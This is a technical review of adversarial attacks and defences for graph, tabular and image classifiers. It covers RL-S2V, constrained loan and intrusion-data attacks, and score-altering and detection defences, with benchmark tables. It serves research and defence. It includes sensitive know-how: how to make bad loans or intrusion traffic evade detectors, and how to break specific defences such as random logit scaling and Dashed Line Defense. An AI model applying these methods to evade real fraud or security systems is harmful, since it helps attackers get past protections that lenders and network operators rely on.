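A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships. Graph neural networks classify whole graphs or single nodes, and an attacker can try to mislead them by adding or removing edges. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), Dai, Li and colleagues designed one such attack, RL-S2V, for targets that return only labels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes it as the first black-box attack of this kind to use reinforcement learning.

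The difficulty is the number of possible changes. In a graph with 100 nodes, the attacker could add or remove an edge between any of 4,950 pairs of nodes. RL-S2V instead chooses the two ends of the edge one at a time. The agent scores all 100 nodes to pick the first end, then the other 99 to pick the second, for 199 scores in all. The number of scores grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square.

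To choose the first node well, the agent has to predict how good the best second choice will be:

$$Q_1(s,u)=\max_v Q_2(s,u,v).$$

Here s is the current graph, u and v are the two nodes, and Q₂ estimates the final reward after changing the edge between them. If node A's possible partners have estimates of 0.2, 0.7 and −0.1, A's own value should be 0.7. A separate network learns to predict that value directly, so the agent doesn't have to examine every pair. The agent receives a reward only after the last edge change, and it is 1 if the model errs and −1 otherwise.

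Dai and colleagues first attacked a model that counted how many separate parts a graph had, from one to three. The attack may not add an edge between two parts, because that would change the correct answer, and a simple program can detect every such edge.

On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, one version of the model was 97.5% accurate. Random valid changes lowered its accuracy to 82.8%, and RL-S2V lowered it to 58.7%. A genetic search with access to the model's scores lowered it slightly further, to 53.7%, but with 100 candidates and 10 rounds it would need around 1,000 queries per graph. RL-S2V had trained on the graphs in this test. On 150 new graphs, it still lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 58.0% without querying the target, compared with 86.0% for random changes.

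The second set of tests used three citation networks of scientific papers and a network of online transactions. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the node under attack. The table shows the model's accuracy on nodes that RL-S2V had not trained on, again without queries. The last column comes from trying every allowed deletion, so no attack could lower accuracy further.

| Network | No attack | Random deletion | RL-S2V | Best possible deletion |
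|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.6% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Cora | 80.2% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| Pubmed | 80.4% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Transactions | 91.9% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 88.9% |

RL-S2V achieved between 55% and 93% of the largest possible drop in accuracy, so it had learned something general about which edges matter. But an attacker who can query the target model hardly needs a policy here, because a paper in Citeseer has fewer than three links on average and trying all the nearby deletions usually takes few queries. The policy is useful when the attacker can't query the model about the target node.

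Nobody could check the correct label after an edge deletion in these real networks, so Dai and colleagues relied on the change being small. They warned that deleting two or more edges could be too large a change when nodes have so few.

Later attacks changed which actions the agent could take. According to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), Sun and colleagues argued in 2020 that adding new nodes, such as forged accounts, is more realistic than changing existing edges. The survey also describes ReWatt, which outperformed RL-S2V, partly because of a better balance between adding and removing edges, according to its designers.

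### Tables

A row in a table can break rules that no single column reveals. Suppose an applicant asks for $12,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, charged monthly. The monthly payment is

$$\frac{12{,}000\times 0.01}{1-1.01^{-36}}\approx \$398.57.$$

If an attacker lowers the loan to $10,000 without changing the payment to $332.14, both numbers look normal, but the row describes an impossible loan. A mask that checks one column at a time would forbid changing either number. The attacker can instead change the loan amount and recalculate the payment in the same step, which is called a repair.

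*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduces two attacks that account for such rules. The first, CPGD, follows the model's gradient and subtracts a penalty for each broken rule. If the rule is that an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty could be the number of excess accounts. The second, MOEVA, uses a genetic search to look for small changes that cause an error and satisfy the rules.

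*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) adds a repair step and better step-size control to CPGD to make CAPGD, then combines CAPGD with MOEVA to make CAA. Its rules cover columns the attacker can't change, each column's range and type (such as whole number or category), and relations between columns.

One of their datasets contains real loans from Lending Club, an American lender. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives both nine and ten as the number of rules linking its columns. The attacks try to make bad loans look good. The next table shows the percentage of bad loans that five neural networks still identified under attack, counting any invalid row as a failed attack. LowProFool is an older gradient attack that ignores relations between columns.

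| Model | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

Four of the five models fail badly against an attack that handles the rules properly, although all five look safe against the first two attacks. The rules stop attacks that handle them poorly, but many valid rows can still fool the model.

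Unlike CAPGD, genetic search methods such as MOEVA don't need the model's gradient, and they sometimes find valid adversarial examples that CAPGD misses. On network traffic records with 360 rules, CAPGD found no valid adversarial examples against any of the five models. Adding MOEVA cut TabNet's accuracy from 96% to zero and VIME's from 95% to 41%, but the other three models lost little or no accuracy.

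None of these attacks learns a policy. A policy could choose among complete changes, such as "lower the loan by $1,000 and recalculate the payment", and a mask could stop it from changing columns that the lender controls. It would have to beat genetic search to be worth training. Simpler black-box attacks are also scarce. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that researchers had adapted far fewer gradient-free attacks than gradient-based ones to respect such rules.

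Ignoring the rules can also make a model look weaker than it is, if a test counts invalid rows as successful attacks. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran two label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack and the later HopSkipJump, on a network intrusion detector, with and without rules. The detector used two numerical and two categorical columns and was 99.3% accurate on the 1,000 unaltered records.

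| Attack | Goal | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Change the label | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | Change the label | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | Get the label "benign" | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Get the label "benign" | 100% | 12.2% |

Without rules for what counts as valid input, the attacks treated each possible category as an ordinary number. HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in fields that can hold only 0 or 1. When the rules were applied, the attacks rounded their finished results to valid ones, which often undid the change that had fooled the model.

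ZOO failed on every record, with or without rules, probably because its tiny test steps measured a slope of zero. The detector is built from decision trees, whose scores stay constant between thresholds.

A2PM, an attack suited to tables, changed the label of 89.2% of the records while keeping categories and whole numbers valid. The other attacks' low success rates are therefore due more to late rounding than to the detector's strength. But these validity rules don't link one column to another, so even A2PM's records could contain combinations that never occur in real traffic.

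## Which defences hold against attackers who query scores?

A defender can add noise to the inputs, alter the scores, search past queries for signs of an attack, or train the model to resist small changes. The main tests of noise and altered scores used image models. These defences may work differently on sentences and medical records, because replacing one word or code can shift a score much more than faintly changing a few pixels.

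### Noise on the input

Random Noise Defense, which Qin and colleagues analysed in 2021, adds a small random number to every pixel value before the image reaches the model. The predicted label usually stays the same, but the difference between two scores reflects the noise as well as the attacker's change. The defence works better when the noise is larger relative to the attacker's test steps. When both were 0.01, the noise did almost nothing to stop NES on CIFAR-10. An attacker can respond with larger steps, but these make the gradient estimate less accurate.

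The attacker can also send the same input several times and average the replies. Suppose each reply is the true margin plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The sum of n replies has variance ns², so their average has variance s²/n. The standard deviation of the average is therefore s/√n, and halving it takes four times as many queries.

To compare two inputs, the attacker subtracts one average from the other, and the difference has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). If the true difference is Δ and the noise is roughly normal, getting its sign right 95% of the time requires

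$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

queries for each input.

If the noise has s = 0.02 and a faint change to an image moves the margin by 0.002, the attacker needs about 541 queries per input, or nearly 1,100 for one comparison. With only one query per input, they would get the sign wrong 47% of the time. If replacing a word moves the margin by 0.1, they would get the sign wrong only about once in 5,000 comparisons with one query per input. Noise that makes an attack on images impractical may therefore barely slow an attack on text.

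A defender also can't add a small random number to a diagnosis code. They could instead add noise to the code's embedding or to the score. They could also swap codes at random, but this might change what the record means.

Against input noise, averaging repeated queries recovers the model's average score over noisy copies of the image, not its score on the exact image. Qin and colleagues argue that this limits what averaging can achieve, based on an upper bound on the attacker's error. Fu and colleagues point out that an upper bound can't show that an attack must do badly.

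In tests on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten replies raised Square Attack's success rate from 65% to 83% but lowered that of NES from 24% to 22%. NES's steps were a twentieth the size of the noise, so averages of ten replies were still far too noisy, and each step took ten times as many queries. The defence lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%.

Noise doesn't necessarily stop an attack that uses reinforcement learning either. REINFORCE already averages rewards over many samples, so independent noise with a mean of zero slows learning but doesn't change the average direction of the policy updates.

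### Scaling the scores at random

A defender can leave the input alone and alter the scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply the model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, by a new random number m for every query. If the true probabilities of two classes are p_i and p_j, the reported ones satisfy

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m .$$

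Since m is always positive, the classes stay in the same order and the model's accuracy doesn't change, but the margin can go up or down by a lot. The table applies this to the cat, dog and fox example from the first section, with invented values of m.

| Input | True margin | m | Reported margin | ln(cat/dog) ÷ ln(cat/fox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Change A | 0.09 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
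| Change B | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Change A would help the attacker, but they see the margin rise and reject it. They accept change B, which takes them further from success.

On ImageNet, with m drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1,000, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 from 100% to 49% and SignHunter's from 100% to 21%. With a range of 0.5 to 10, the success rates were 60% for Square Attack and 24% for SignHunter.

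The defence worsens calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the defence raised this error from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one.

The increase looks small because the model's error rate was low, also 4.5%. A model that always gave 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, and the wider range evidently produces nearly the same behaviour. More than 99.9% of the values it draws are above 1, and most are in the hundreds, so the top score is nearly always close to 1. Such scores tell a user little more than the label does. On a harder task, with 75% accuracy, the same behaviour would give a calibration error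 of about 25%.

Dashtbani and colleagues also found that this defence slows attackers who query each candidate repeatedly and average the replies, but doesn't stop most of their attacks. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 36% to 40% of images with one query per candidate and on 72% to 74% with 100 queries per candidate. With 100, successful attacks took over 2,000 queries on average, compared with 115 against an undefended model.

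An attacker may be able to get around the defence with far fewer queries. The defence multiplies every gap between logits by the same m, so dividing one gap by another cancels m. The last column of the table shows this ratio, which ranks the three inputs correctly whatever values of m the defence draws. It reaches zero when the dog and cat logits are equal. An attacker who sees at least three scores, to enough digits, could minimise the ratio instead of the margin. Averaging doesn't use this weakness, so the results above probably overstate how well the defence would hold against an attacker who understood it.

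Random scaling can hide the large score changes that a word substitution causes, which ordinary noise often can't. But the ratio of score gaps would work just as well for text or diagnosis codes if the model has at least three classes, because a two-class model has only one gap.

### Trapping the search

AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), a 2022 defence, alters the scores by a fixed rule. In its simplest version, an attacker's real progress looks like a setback over most of the range. An attacker who notices this can accept changes that appear to hurt the attack. Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to prevent this workaround by making the reported margin unreliable in both directions.

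The defence divides the margin, measured in logits, into intervals of length 6, and each interval into 50 strips. For a true margin L between 0 and 6, it alternates from strip to strip between reporting 1.8 + 0.7L and 1.8 − 0.3L.

| True margin | Formula for that strip | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1.8 + 0.7L | 5.23 |
| 4.7 | 1.8 − 0.3L | 0.39 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 − 0.3L | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 + 0.7L | 3.20 |
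| 0.4 | 1.8 − 0.3L | 1.68 |

When the true margin falls from 4.9 to 4.7, the margin the attacker sees drops sharply to 0.39, so the attacker accepts the change. Every candidate in the interval with a lower true margin then looks worse, so the search is stuck unless a single change takes the true margin below zero.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet against Square Attack, with up to 2,500 queries and four rules for accepting changes. The table shows a WideResNet-50's accuracy under attack on images it had classified correctly before the attack.

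| How the attacker accepts changes | No defence | AAA, simplest version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only improvements | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accepts a worse change | 36.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Does so less often as time passes | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

The defence keeps the predicted labels, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and attackers can't defeat it by reversing direction. Its lowest accuracy under attack is 60.9%, which Fu and colleagues treat as the measure of its robustness to an adaptive attacker. But the tactic that produced this result is a weak attack, since it leaves even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. A better adaptive attack could lower the defended model's accuracy much further.

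Within this interval, the first formula always gives at least 1.8 and the second never gives more than 1.8, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which formula the defence used and reverse it. For example, a reported margin of 0.39 must come from the second formula, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.39)/0.3 = 4.7. The same calculation works in every other interval and takes no extra queries. None of the four tactics uses it. Keeping the settings secret would make this harder, but an attacker could probably estimate them from the pattern of replies.

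The defence can also badly distort confidence. In a two-class model, a logit margin of 4.7 gives 99% confidence, but the reported margin of 0.39 gives only 60%.

Discrete inputs weaken the trap because a single edit can make a large jump. For a version that chooses between the formulas at random, Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search succeeds with a probability of at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\rfloor},$$

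where p is the chance of using the first formula, τ is the interval length and ε is the most that one step can change the margin. The starting margin must be at least τ. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, steps of at most 0.5 give a limit of 1 in 2,048. If replacing a word can move the margin by 2, the limit is 1 in 4, which is not much of a guarantee.

### Pointing the gradient the wrong way

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's gradients to choose the altered scores. For each query, the defence calculates how the logits respond to changes in the input, then searches for a nearby set of probabilities that keeps the same top class but whose apparent gradient points away from the true one.

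For very small steps in random directions, an angle of θ degrees between the two gradients gives the attacker the wrong sign θ/180 of the time. The scores are useless at 90 degrees, because the sign is wrong half the time, but at 180 degrees the sign is always wrong, which would help an attacker who knew to reverse it. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed between about 25 and 28 degrees, which would mislead the attacker in roughly 15% of comparisons.

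On CIFAR-10, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31% when the attacker could make up to 1,000 queries per image. An error in the sign of 15% of comparisons seems too small to explain such a large drop, but Square Attack takes large steps, so the angle at one point describes only part of what the attacker encounters.

The defence doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the model about 15% slower. It also changes the scores more than the alternatives do. On ImageNet it moved an average of 29% of the probability from one class to another, compared with about 17% for random scaling and 6% for input noise. Javeri and colleagues don't report a calibration error, but users who rely on the scores would probably notice changes of this size.

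The tests against informed attackers are less convincing. On ViT-B/16, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 34% of images. It succeeded on 24% when it averaged ten replies and on 30% when it reversed direction after getting stuck, so neither adaptation helped. Averaging was bound to fail because this defence gives the same reply every time. Javeri and colleagues take 30% as the worst case and compare it with 36% for random scaling, but the ordinary attack's 34% reduces the defence's lead to only about two points.

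It is also unclear how the defence would work on discrete inputs. Its mathematical guarantee weakens and eventually disappears as the attacker's steps get larger. Attacks on text often test whole substitutions without following a gradient, so a misleading gradient may not stop them.

### What altered scores can't hide

Random scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all leave the predicted label unchanged, so they have no effect on label-only attacks such as REPLICANT. At best, these defences leave a score-based attacker with only the labels to work from. A provider whose users don't need scores could get the same protection by not returning them.

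Even without useful scores, an attacker can see when the label changes. Square Attack's successes took an average of only 14 queries in the ImageNet tests with the wider range of random scaling, and 11 against gradient confusion on CIFAR-10. So most of these successes probably came from the first few patterns of stripes and squares, before the attacker had much use for the scores. Only a model that resists such patterns can stop them.

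### Looking for attacks in the query history

A score-based attacker usually sends many slightly different versions of one input, which ordinary users rarely do. A service can store its recent queries, or compact fingerprints of them, and flag a new query that is too similar to several of them. Unlike defences that alter scores, this one leaves every reply unchanged until the service suspects an attack.

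Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long gaps between queries, which forces the service to store and search a much longer history. Attackers who know about this kind of detection have found ways to weaken it.

False alarms can be a serious problem even when they are rare. Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 customers are attackers, and the detector catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. About 100 of its 110 alarms would be false. Blocking every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers, and investigating each one would take time.

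The false-alarm rate would probably be higher for many discrete inputs, because near-copies are common in ordinary use. A patient's record after a new visit contains nearly all the old codes, a writer may submit several drafts of the same paragraph, and an app's next version shares most of its code with the last. A detector would have to distinguish these from an attack such as PWWS, which can send hundreds of versions with one word changed. Counting near-copies would help, since few writers submit hundreds of drafts, but it wouldn't help much against REPLICANT, which often needs only a few queries per program.

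Detection works well alongside random defences. Dashtbani and colleagues note that an attacker who has to repeat queries is easier to detect, and sending the same image 100 times is very conspicuous.

### Changing the model

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool. The developer creates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to label them correctly. This takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

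Qin and colleagues compared it with random noise, testing each alone and both together. They allowed the attacks 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and tuned the attacks' settings, including how many replies to average. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the attacks' success rates.

| Model | Defence | Accuracy | NES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | None | 96.6% | 99% | 98% |
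| WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | Noise | 93.6% | 95% | 88% |
| WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19% | 50% |
| WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | Both | 87.4% | 16% | 27% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | None | 74.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Noise | 73.0% | 76% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Adversarial training | 61.6% | 28% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Both | 58.2% | 14% | 61% |

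Adversarial training defended against NES much better than noise did, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points and Square Attack still succeeded on 84% of images. Combining adversarial training with noise worked best. Adversarially trained models tolerate noise better, so Qin and colleagues could add two and a half times as much to them as to ordinary models.

Krone and colleagues tested their attack RIBA on a robust CIFAR-10 model with a smaller budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). It succeeded on about 18% of images, the same share as projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that repeatedly follows the model's true gradient. This is encouraging for the defender, because an attack that works from scores should have beaten PGD if the defence had worked only by hiding the gradient. The result also means that keeping the parameters secret gave this model little extra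 protection against these two attacks.

Developers can use adversarial training on discrete inputs too. Xu, He and colleagues proposed a version for categorical data in 2023, and developers can train a malware detector on programs altered by REPLICANT. A detector trained this way should resist the changes on REPLICANT's list, so a fair test would include changes that are not on it.

The choice of training examples matters more for text and clinical records than for images, because an edit may change the correct answer. For example, SurvAttack added heart attacks to records, and word substitutions can reverse a review's meaning. A model trained to ignore such edits might resist the same attack but predict less accurately on real records and reviews.
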